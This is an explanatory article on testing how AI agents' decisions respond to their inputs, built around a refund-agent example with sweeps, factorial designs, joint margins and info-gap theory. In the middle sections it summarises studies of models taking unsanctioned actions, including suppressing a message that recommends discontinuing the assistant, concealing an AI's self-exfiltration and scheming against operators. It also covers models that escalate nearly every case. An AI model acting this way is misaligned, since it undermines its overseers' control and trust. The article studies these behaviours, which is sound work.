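The size of the loss moves the lead by $33 when the claim is more doubtful, but by only $9 when the claim is very likely to be valid, which isn't enough to reverse the decision. The two inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The $21 bar in the tornado chart shows the effect of the loss only when the probability that the claim is valid is at its base value of 0.93. Adding the two unfavourable changes from the chart would predict a lead of −$12.50 when both inputs are at their worst values, which is $6 better than the true figure.

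Errors in two inputs may well have the same cause. For example, an organised fraud ring could make claims less likely to be valid and each invalid payment more expensive. McNamee and Celona vary such inputs together and give them a single bar. The joint margin is more general and covers all the inputs at once.

Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show the problem with varying one input at a time. In a cube with sides of length 1, each side represents the range of one input. Moving half a unit from the centre along one axis at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the cube, so the method leaves nearly all the possible combinations unexplored. They conclude that the method is adequate only if the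 model is known to be linear.

The percentage somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the missed combinations have several inputs near their extremes at once and may be very unlikely. The problem hardly matters for the refund decision, since a spreadsheet can quickly calculate every corner. But nobody has a formula for how an agent responds to its prompt, and there is little reason to assume the response is linear.

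The alternative is a factorial design, which tests combinations of inputs. Suppose a tester has 160 runs to vary three features of a claim, each with two versions. One-at-a-time testing needs four settings (the original and three changes) with 40 runs each, so each effect is estimated by comparing 40 runs with 40. A full factorial design tests all eight combinations with 20 runs each. Each version of a feature appears in half of the 160 runs, so each effect is estimated by comparing 80 runs with 80. For average payment rates of 85 and 60 percent, this narrows the 95 percent interval for the difference from about ±19 points to about ±13 without adding runs. The same runs can also reveal interactions between features.

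### Charting what the agent responds to

The refund tornado ranks the inputs that should matter, given the company's costs. A second chart could rank features by how much they change the agent's payment rate. Each bar would show the difference in that rate between two versions of one feature, such as a polite and an angry customer. Comparing the two charts would reveal relevant inputs that the agent neglects and irrelevant ones that affect its decisions. This comparison extends decision analysis, and nobody seems to have published one for a working agent.

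Sampling noise alone can produce a chart that looks like a tornado. Suppose an agent pays 85 percent of the time, and a tester varies twelve features that have no effect on it, comparing 80 runs at one setting with 80 at another for each feature. The longest bar would average about 11 percentage points. The chart should therefore mark the noise floor, and the tester should remeasure the top few features with fresh runs.

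Choosing the ranges is also harder. A loss can plausibly lie between $50 and $350, but the tone of a complaint has no obvious equivalent range. An analyst could easily chart a very angry customer against a slightly incomplete order history and conclude that tone matters more.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

The largest experiment of this kind is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It studied what makes language models more likely to take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. The researchers put 23 models, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 11 simulated workplaces where they could take such an action. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the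 assistant. In another, an AI security analyst could fail to report that an AI had copied itself out of the company's systems. GPT-5 judged from the transcripts whether each model had taken the unsanctioned action.

They varied twelve factors. They called six of them strategic, because these should matter to an AI that pursues a goal and calculates how to achieve it:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
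|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions against actions that people would disapprove of |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the AI's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
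| Whether people can see its reasoning | Label that marks the AI's reasoning |

Most factors had between two and eight possible values, which makes more than seven million combinations in a single workplace. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 samples. A few factors didn't fit every workplace, and the researchers found it hard to design situations in which all twelve could vary sensibly. A refund test would have the same problem, since a first-time customer, for example, can't have a long order history.

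To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

ln[P/(1 − P)] = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂.

Here P is the probability of the unsanctioned action, b is a baseline for the model and workplace, and c₁ to c₁₂ are the contributions of the twelve factors' values. P/(1 − P) is the odds, so a probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Changing one factor's value multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio, whatever values the other factors have.

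Goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against unwanted actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* estimates that goal instructions and goal conflict each had an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5. When either had a clear effect on a model in a given workplace, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour 92 percent of the time. Whether people would review the action and whether it would work had small effects, and the reasoning label made almost no difference. Among the variations specific to some workplaces, minor ones, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, had almost no effect, while changes relevant to the task, such as the stated bar for reporting an incident, had large effects.

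Some inputs may rank higher partly because the scenarios changed them more strongly. As Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios often discussed goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, whereas the clues about whether an action would work tended to be more subtle. Tornado charts have the same problem, since a factor can rank low because the testers changed it only slightly.

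### Why use odds ratios

Percentage points can make very different changes look alike. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four points, but the first makes the action five times as common and the second makes it only slightly more common. The odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that changes from 1 to 2 percent, 5 to 10, 33 to 50 and 96 to 98 all roughly double the odds. Odds ratios are therefore better for comparing a factor's influence on models that start from very different rates, but they are easy to misread as multiples of the rate itself. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent, which is nearly 1.5 times the original rate, but it raises a rate of 50 percent only to 60 percent.

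The cost of added errors depends on how many percentage points the error rate rises. Suppose a change in the prompt doubles the odds that the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim like the one in the base case, and each wrong refusal costs $265 on average. A rise from 1 to 2 percent adds $2.65 per claim, while a rise from 33 to 50 percent, which has about the same odds ratio, adds about $45. Testers should rank features by odds ratio to learn what sways the agent, but convert the results back into rates and costs to decide what to fix first.

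### How much the strategic factors explain

Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how much of the models' behaviour each group of factors explained. They compared how well the regression fitted the data with no factors, with each group alone and with both. To calculate the strategic share, they averaged the improvement from adding the six strategic factors to an empty regression and the improvement from adding them to one that already contained the other six. They then divided that average by the improvement from using all twelve. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the others then improves the fit by 100 minus 50, or 50 units, so the strategic share is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, or 55 percent.

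The actual figure was slightly above half, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it was between 30 and 70 percent. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI cautions that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since choosing different factors might have changed it. The result is decent evidence that both kinds of factor matter, but the 50 percent figure means little by itself.

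Some of the effect of goals may also come from behaviour few people would object to. In one workplace, a user told the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as an unsanctioned action. Recent Claude models often asked the user for confirmation first, especially when there was a goal conflict. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this workplace and three others in which the unsanctioned action was debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The effects of the other factors changed little. For the refund agent, asking is a separate action with its own drawback, so a chart that counted asking as a failure to pay would also be misleading.

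The random design could have revealed interactions, but the analysis mostly averaged over them. Järviniemi and colleagues checked only whether three other factors changed the effect of an action's chance of working, and found no significant effect. They expected most interactions to be small and hard to measure. In a sample of models and workplaces, they estimated that the regression captured only about half of the predictable variation in behaviour on average, even with extra factors specific to each workplace. Interactions may account for some of the rest.

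Such a regression could miss the combined effect of two inputs. Suppose a refund agent pays 85 percent of the time, 75 percent if only the order history is missing, and 75 percent if only the policy document is out of date. A regression without interactions would predict about 61 percent when both problems occur. If the true rate were 20 percent, only a test of that combination would reveal it.

### Avoiding circular analysis

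Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their workplaces, so they had to edit the scenarios until some appeared. This kind of editing can make an input seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a tester keeps rewriting a scenario with an angry customer until the refund agent pays an invalid claim, then swaps in a polite customer and sees fewer payments. The anger may not have mattered. The tester chose the other details because they produced payments with an angry customer, and some of that success was luck or specific to that exact version, so almost any change would have lowered the rate.

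To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each edit on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. They kept edits that raised the average rate, rather than the rate in the one situation where they expected trouble. However, they sampled the conditions they suspected of causing trouble more often than others, with goal conflict present in 75 percent of samples. They accept that this could have biased the estimates somewhat, making rarer conditions look less prone to unsanctioned behaviour than they were.

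The method keeps comparisons between factors valid, but it can't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios still came from a search for misbehaviour. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they might be in a test, so it is less certain that they would respond the same way in real use.

### Which information does most damage when it is wrong

The refund agent gets information from several places, and any of them can be faulty. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer-service agent that approves a prohibited refund because its policy document is out of date. They tested four channels of information: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool descriptions. They corrupted each channel in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant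 or making something incorrect, for a total of twelve combinations.

They ran ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and awards partial credit. Toolathlon requires agents to operate a range of software applications, and scores each task as pass or fail. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once with each of the twelve corruptions. When a corruption removed something the agent needed, a simulated user could supply it, but only if the agent asked.

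All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell 15.3 points on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, at 26.4 percent against 21.8 percent, but neither comparison is very informative because only one of the benchmarks gives partial credit. Results differed more between models than between benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6 percent of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4.4 percent, although their original scores were similar.

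The most damaging channel depended on the benchmark. On APEX-Agents, corrupted procedures did the most harm of the four channels, and irrelevant additions did the most harm of the three types of corruption, though several combinations were about equally damaging. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination. A chart with one bar for each channel and one for each type of corruption would put the user's request and missing information at the top, but only crossing the two factors shows that most of the damage came from the two together. Xu and colleagues never corrupted two channels at once, however, so their results don't show whether an agent that copes with an outdated policy and a missing order number separately would cope with both at once.

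These rankings are less certain than the overall losses. They come from only five of the ten models, because the others lacked separate scores for each combination on both benchmarks. Each version was run only once, so some of the differences must be random, and on Toolathlon a single task is worth four points of a model's original score. A company would do better to copy the experiment's design than to rely on its ranking, especially since the ranking changed between two sets of office tasks.

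Xu and colleagues also found that the size of an edit did not predict its effect well. In runs of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, making a tool's description false lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. They suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. But each figure is based on about 20 cases, so 21 points is a net loss of four tasks and 5 points is a loss of one.

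Agents may not detect such faults. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a corrupted task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned a possible problem. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later steps. A refund agent that behaved this way wouldn't ask the reviewer about a claim with a false order date, because it would accept the date as correct.

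A single feature can also outweigh all the others. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that its operators would not want. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 percent to below 10 percent. That is more than a tenfold change in the odds, compared with a factor of about 1.5 for goal conflict in AISI's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI's is an average over many models and situations, which can hide a feature that is decisive in only one of them. Removing a tool made little difference to Hunyuan-3-High's success rate, so a tester can't tell how much the available tools matter without varying them for the agent and action in question.

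## Finding the boundary and the distance to it

Comparing two versions of a claim can show that an input matters, but not the value at which the agent's choice changes. A tester can find that value by running a sweep, which means changing one relevant quantity in small steps, running the agent many times at each step, and plotting how often it takes each action. The plot shows where the agent switches actions and how abruptly. Researchers have run sweeps on language models. The joint margin, which covers several inputs at once, comes from decision analysis, and nobody seems to have published one for a working agent.

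### Running a sweep

Suppose the refund agent consults a fraud-checking tool that reports what share of similar claims proved valid. The tester changes only this figure and leaves the $200 loss and the $20 reviewer in the agent's instructions. The results might look like this, with no refusals anywhere in the range:

| Stated chance that the claim is valid | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
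|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 8% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Agent asks | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% | 3% |

The two rates cross at 0.86, which is the agent's implicit threshold. Given the costs, the threshold should be 0.90, so the agent usually pays claims between 0.86 and 0.90 that it should send to the reviewer. The base-case claim, at 0.93, is seven points above the agent's threshold but only three above the correct one. A tester who looked only at how hard the payment was to flip would overestimate how safe it was.

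Near the crossing, the payment rate rises by about 9 percentage points for each point of probability. A steeper slope lets a tester locate the boundary more precisely. With 40 runs per step, the 95 percent interval for a rate near 50 percent is about ±15 points, so a crossing estimated from one step could be off by nearly two points of probability. With a slope of 3, it could be off by five points. Fitting a curve through all the steps reduces this error.

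A tester can save runs by testing the middle of the range, keeping the half in which the choice changes, and repeating, but this works only if the choice changes just once across the range. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports sweeps of one difficulty at a time in a simulated environment with spreading hazards, hidden parts of the map and periodic teleports, and many of the curves went both up and down. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly accurate when the environment teleported it every 10 steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. A moderate amount of hidden structure hurt GPT-5.2 badly and helped Gemini 3 Pro. These curves show accuracy rather than choices between actions, but if a refund agent's payment rate rose and fell in the same way, it would have several boundaries, and the shortcut would find only one.

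### Where eight models start to act alone

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a sweep of this kind on eight models. In their four main tasks, the model predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In the first turn, the model read the case and a hint about how reliable a prediction was likely to be, then made its prediction. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. Most conditions used 250 cases.

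All eight models escalated less often when the hint implied higher accuracy, but they switched at very different points:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

No prediction can be more than 100 percent accurate, so the last two figures are artefacts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and solved for the accuracy at which the line reached 50 percent. If a model escalated 95 percent of cases at 60 percent accuracy and 65 percent at 100 percent accuracy, the line would not reach 50 percent until accuracy was 120 percent. A figure above 100 means only that the model would escalate most cases even when its prediction was certain to be right, so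 it would be clearer to report that there was no crossing.

The other thresholds are also rough, because each line pools all the tasks and several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy increased. In an extra test with dilemmas about driverless cars, the six models tested escalated between 68 and 100 percent of the time, and the hint made little difference. A sweep finds no boundary if the model's decisions don't depend on the quantity the tester varies.

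The prompts in the main sweep stated no costs, so the thresholds show what the models do by default. The asking rule implies that a threshold t is right when an error costs 1/(1 − t) times as much as asking. GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit a business whose errors cost about twice as much as a person's time, and Llama 4 Maverick's would suit one whose errors cost about 12 times as much. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the best threshold is 75 percent, and no model's threshold was within five points of that. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was much more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

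A threshold measured with hints doesn't show what a model does when it has to judge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore removed the hints and recorded how often each model escalated. They then used the earlier curve to find the accuracy that matched this escalation rate, and took it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but only because large errors cancelled out. In individual conditions, its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. This method is less reliable when the curve goes up and down, because several accuracies can then match one escalation rate. Even so, errors this large would matter for a refund agent that had no fraud-checking tool and had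 to rely on its own judgment.

### Moving the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to make two models' thresholds match a cost ratio of 4, meaning that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the hinted accuracy was below 75 percent and acted when it was above. In some conditions the prompt stated the cost ratio, and in others the model reasoned more before answering.

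| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did almost nothing for Qwen unless it also reasoned. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less. Part of the improvement was expected, since in the first row the models are scored against a cost ratio they hadn't been given. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight.

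Those errors matter more the farther they are from the boundary, but each counts the same in the scores. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong action a penalty of 4. Acting at an accuracy of 74 percent then has an average penalty of 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, which is 0.04 more than asking. Acting at 50 percent has an average penalty of 2, which is 1 more than asking, or 25 times the excess at 74 percent.

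Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. They used cost ratios from 2 to 50 and left out the film task to test whether the method carried over. The trained model made only one error across all the tasks, including films. It was on an exact tie, where acting and escalating had the same expected cost, so the error made no difference to the expected cost. The worked answers didn't cover ties, because they only said whether the expected cost "exceeds" or "is below" 1.

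Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. It still made the right choice about 84 percent of the time overall. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98 percent, so any figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75 percent, close to the invented figures, and only 48 to 68 percent of the choices were correct. The training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. The experiments covered only two-way predictions with fixed, known costs, so it is unclear how well such training would work for an agent with many possible actions.

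### How sharply the choice changes

Two agents can have the same boundary and behave quite differently near it. One might switch from asking to paying within a point of probability, while the other wavers over ten. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures this with the softmax function, the same formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. Here it applies to the expected value of each action. If the refund agent is choosing between paying and asking, and paying leads by L dollars, then

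probability of paying = 1/(1 + e^(−kL)).

The slope k measures how strongly the agent responds to each dollar. At k = 0, it pays half the time whatever the costs. As k grows, it comes closer to always choosing the cheaper action. In the base case, paying leads by $6:

| Slope per dollar | Chance of paying with a $6 lead | Range of leads over which the payment rate goes from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
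| 0.2 | 77% | −$11 to +$11 |
| 1 | 99.8% | −$2.20 to +$2.20 |

These figures assume the agent's boundary is in the right place. The agent in the sweep above also has a slope of about 0.2, but it switches at 0.86 instead of 0.90. It therefore treats the $6 lead as if it were $14 and pays the base-case claim about 94 percent of the time. A tester needs both the crossing and the slope to predict how often an agent will pay.

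The slope also needs a fixed scale. If an agent valued every outcome twice as highly but had half the slope, its choices would be the same. Helzner fixes the scale by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. He proves that choices then reveal the slope, provided the expected values are known and not all equal. The agent's beliefs and values are much harder to separate, because a change in one can offset a change in the other.

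The refund sweep has the same problem. An agent that switches at 0.86 might be treating a wrong payment as a loss of $143 instead of $200, treating the reviewer's time as costing 1.4 times its actual price, or adding four points to every probability it reads. A second sweep that holds the claim at 0.93 and varies the reviewer's cost could rule out some of these explanations. An agent with accurate inputs would switch at $14, one that made either of the first two errors at $10, and one that inflated the probability at $6. No further sweep of this kind could distinguish the first two errors, because the boundary depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

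In Helzner's simulations, realistic amounts of data were enough to estimate the slope well but not to separate beliefs from values. Adding choices with known odds makes the values recoverable in theory, but in practice it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1 percent when the total number of choices was held fixed.

Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several gambles to take, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. In both tasks, GPT-4o became clearly less sensitive to expected value as the temperature rose. On the gambles, its slope fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. These slopes are for expected value on the scale from 0 to 1, so at a slope of 100, an advantage of 0.01 gives a 73 percent chance of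 choosing the better of two options.

Claude's results were inconclusive in both tasks. On the insurance claims, Helzner calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 36 or more per unit of temperature. GPT-4o's drop on that task was about 25, so the experiment could have missed a drop that size in Claude. Helzner also warns against treating the slope as a general score for rationality, because it depends on the fitted model and the choices offered. It is better suited to comparing one agent under different settings.

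A single number can also fail to show which kinds of cases an agent handles badly. In *AI Decision Evaluation* (2026), Helzner contrasts a system whose choices vary when two options are nearly tied, which may do little harm, with one that handles ordinary cases well but neglects unlikely disasters. A sweep over routine $200 claims would miss the second problem, so the tester should repeat the sweep on high-stakes cases.

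Pooling different claims can distort the slope as well. Suppose an agent switches abruptly at 0.82 for half the claims and at 0.94 for the rest. The average payment rate would be about 50 percent between 0.82 and 0.94, so the agent would seem to waver even though it decides each claim consistently.

### When several estimates are wrong at once

A sweep measures the distance to the boundary along one input. The joint margin measures it when all the inputs are wrong at once, each in the unfavourable direction and by the same share of its plausible range. The margin is the largest such share that does not reverse the decision. It can be calculated from the costs and the ranges alone, without running the agent.

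For the refund claim, the unfavourable ends of the ranges are a loss of $350 instead of $200, a 0.89 chance of validity instead of 0.93, and a reviewer who costs $15 instead of $20. Let a be the share of the way that each input moves towards its unfavourable end. The lead of paying over asking is then

lead = (20 − 5a) − (0.07 + 0.04a) × (200 + 150a) = 6 − 23.5a − 6a².

At a = 0, this is the $6 lead of the base case. It falls to zero at a ≈ 0.24, where paying and asking cost the same. All three inputs are then 24 percent of the way to their limits: the loss is about $236, the chance of validity is about 0.92 and the reviewer costs about $18.80.

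| What changes | Share of the range needed to reach a tie | Value at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 57% | $286 |
| Chance of validity alone | 75% | 0.90 |
| Reviewer's cost alone | 120% | $14 |
| All three together | 24% | $236, 0.92 and $18.80 |

The reviewer's cost cannot reverse the decision by itself, but it still reduces the joint margin. Checking the inputs separately would make the decision appear to withstand errors more than twice as large as it can.

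The joint margin lets us compare claims. If the chance of validity were 0.97 instead of 0.93, with the same four points of doubt below it, the joint margin would be about 65 percent. Better information also widens the margin. If company records narrowed the loss to between $150 and $250, the original claim's joint margin would rise from 24 to 35 percent, although the lead would still be $6.

A joint margin of 24 percent is not a probability. If the errors are independent, all three inputs are unlikely to be unfavourable at once, but a large error in one can still reverse the decision. If the errors are also roughly bell-shaped and the ends of the ranges are 10th and 90th percentiles, there is about a 30 percent chance that asking is really the better choice. The joint margin is most informative when the inputs are likely to go wrong together.

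### Info-gap theory and its critics

The joint margin is a simple version of a measure from info-gap decision theory. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory from work on mechanical reliability, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) says its central question is how wrong the models can be while the outcome remains acceptable.

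The analyst starts with a best estimate and surrounds it with a series of sets of possible values, each containing the one before. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) calls the size of the set, h, the horizon of uncertainty. The robustness of an option is the largest h at which even the worst case in the set meets a requirement:

robustness = max{h ≥ 0 : worst result within U(h) ≥ r}.

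Here U(h) is the set of values within horizon h, and r is the lowest acceptable result. For the refund claim, the result is how much better paying is than asking, r is zero, and each set allows every input to be wrong by the same share of its range. This gives a robustness of 0.24.

Ben-Haim's theory usually concerns whether an option is good enough, rather than whether it beats the alternative. This can change which option looks better. Suppose the company can accept an expected cost of up to $30 per claim and judges each action by its own worst case. Paying stays within this limit until the inputs are wrong by about 70 percent of their ranges. Asking stays within it until the reviewer's cost is wrong by 200 percent, so asking is more robust, although paying is cheaper on the best estimates. With a limit of $16, paying stays within the limit for errors of up to about 10 percent, while asking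 exceeds it even if every estimate is right. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal and argues that people should first decide what outcome they need.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, raises two objections to info-gap theory. One is that it isn't new. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from 1945, picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is a special case of this rule. In the proof, the decision-maker chooses both an option and a horizon h, and the payoff is h if the requirement holds throughout the set at that horizon and zero if it fails anywhere. Maximising the worst payoff then gives the info-gap answer. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* similarly shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap solution at a given horizon is the same as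 a worst-case solution. These results affect the theory's claim to originality, but they don't make the calculation wrong.

His other objection, which is more serious for measuring fragility, is that the calculation examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate, and that estimate may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich proves that the robustness stays the same however far the full range of possibilities extends beyond the neighbourhood examined. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60 percent into the first asset. If they are 20 and 20, the most robust plan puts in 50 percent, and its robustness score is almost twice as high. When neither pair of estimates is very reliable, the theory provides no basis for choosing between the two plans.

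The refund claim depends just as much on its starting point. The joint margin of 24 percent is calculated from the agent's estimate of 0.93, and if the agent is overconfident by five points, there is no margin.

The dispute continued in a 2012 issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, called the approach "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue that a worst-case analysis needs a meaningful worst case, which analysts often can't specify. They can still ask how much error a decision tolerates. The more it tolerates, the wider the area around the estimate over which they can be confident.

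Ben-Haim is right that the question makes sense without a known worst case. But his reply leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large, which requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. The joint margin makes this judgment explicit by measuring errors against plausible ranges. At a joint margin of 24 percent, the decision holds across only a small part of the uncertainty, while above 100 percent it would hold for every combination within the ranges. The ranges can themselves be wrong. Sniedovich recommends repeating the analysis from other starting estimates, which takes only moments in a spreadsheet for the refund claim.

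### Searching for combinations that flip the choice

The joint margin is easy to calculate because the lead follows a formula. An agent's response to its prompt has no such formula, so a tester has to search for combinations of changes that flip the agent's choice. Xu and colleagues leave combined faults to future work.

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2026), Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois searched for such combinations in a driving simulator. They had small open models control a car on a highway by choosing to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. They could change the prompt in nine ways: setting a cautious or an aggressive driving style, removing any of four kinds of sensor reading, removing worked examples, adding noise to the readings, or shuffling the order of the details. Every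 prompt had one driving style and at least one kind of reading, so each traffic situation had 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompts. Sampling five answers to each prompt in 20 situations takes 24,000 answers, which they estimate could cost more than $100.

To reduce the number of prompts, Chakraborty and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up combinations one change at a time and explores promising branches more. After each change, the program sampled five actions and scored how undesirable they were, with one score for how much they varied and another for how badly they turned out, for example by causing a crash. The search assigned a reward whenever a change raised the score. They ran it on Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B, once over all 240 combinations and twice over only about 60 of them.

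The partial searches and the full search gave similar estimates of how unstable each model was. With one of the variety scores, 45 percent of the prompts in the full search produced more than two different actions in five attempts, compared with 43 to 45 percent in the partial searches. In the full search, the figure was about 60 percent for Llama and 24 percent for Qwen. A random sample of 60 prompts should also give about the same percentage as the full set, so these results show that a quarter of the prompts was enough to estimate instability, but not that the search was good at finding the most unstable prompts.

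The full search also found more prompts for which a model consistently chose a different action. For a refund agent, these would be the more worrying prompts, because repeated runs of any one of them would produce the same action and give no sign of a problem. A search that looks only for varied actions across runs could miss them. On Llama, scoring the outcomes instead tended to find more of these prompts, but it requires a way to judge how good each action is.

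Some switches in this experiment were not faults, because a car should sometimes act differently when its driving style is aggressive or when it can no longer detect which lane it is in. The researchers had to write the possible changes and the prompt-generating program by hand, which they describe as time-consuming.

Chakraborty and colleagues also used the search results to predict whether a model would waver in a new situation, based on the most similar situation they had already tested. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For Llama, the AUC was 45 with one partial search and 88 with the other, which suggests that 20 situations were too few for dependable predictions.

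Someone testing a refund agent could search the same way, combining changes such as a missing order history, an outdated policy, an angry customer and a wrong purchase date. When a combination flips the decision, they can remove the changes one at a time to see which are necessary. They should then use fresh samples to retest the smallest combination that flips the decision.

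## Margins inside the model

In addition to running prompt sweeps, a tester who can run the model on their own computers can read the scores the model computes for each possible next token and see how close another token came to being chosen. This shows which steps rounding errors can change, but it reveals less about decisions than it may seem to.

### From scores to actions

Researchers call these scores logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a support agent handling a refund dispute, in which each of four possible next tokens stands for an action:

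| Next token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | 64% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 20% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | 14% |
| Deny the request | −1.00 | 2% |

This agent would look up the order every time under greedy decoding, which a temperature of zero is meant to enforce, and 64 percent of the time with sampling.

The token margin is the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, here 1.15 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so the top token is e^1.15, or about 3.2, times as probable as the runner-up. When the margin is zero, the two tokens are equally probable.

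Exact ties occur because computers store the scores with limited precision. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports that in BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values that a score can take are between 0.0625 and 0.25 nats apart. In greedy runs of 19 open models, a median of 1.16 percent of steps had an exact tie for the highest score.

### How one token redirects a run

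In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often rounding changes a token in five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each reply generated in a batch with a reference version that batching could not affect, and stopped counting at the first difference. Between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of steps flipped. In four of the models, the reference token was always among the batched run's three most likely tokens.

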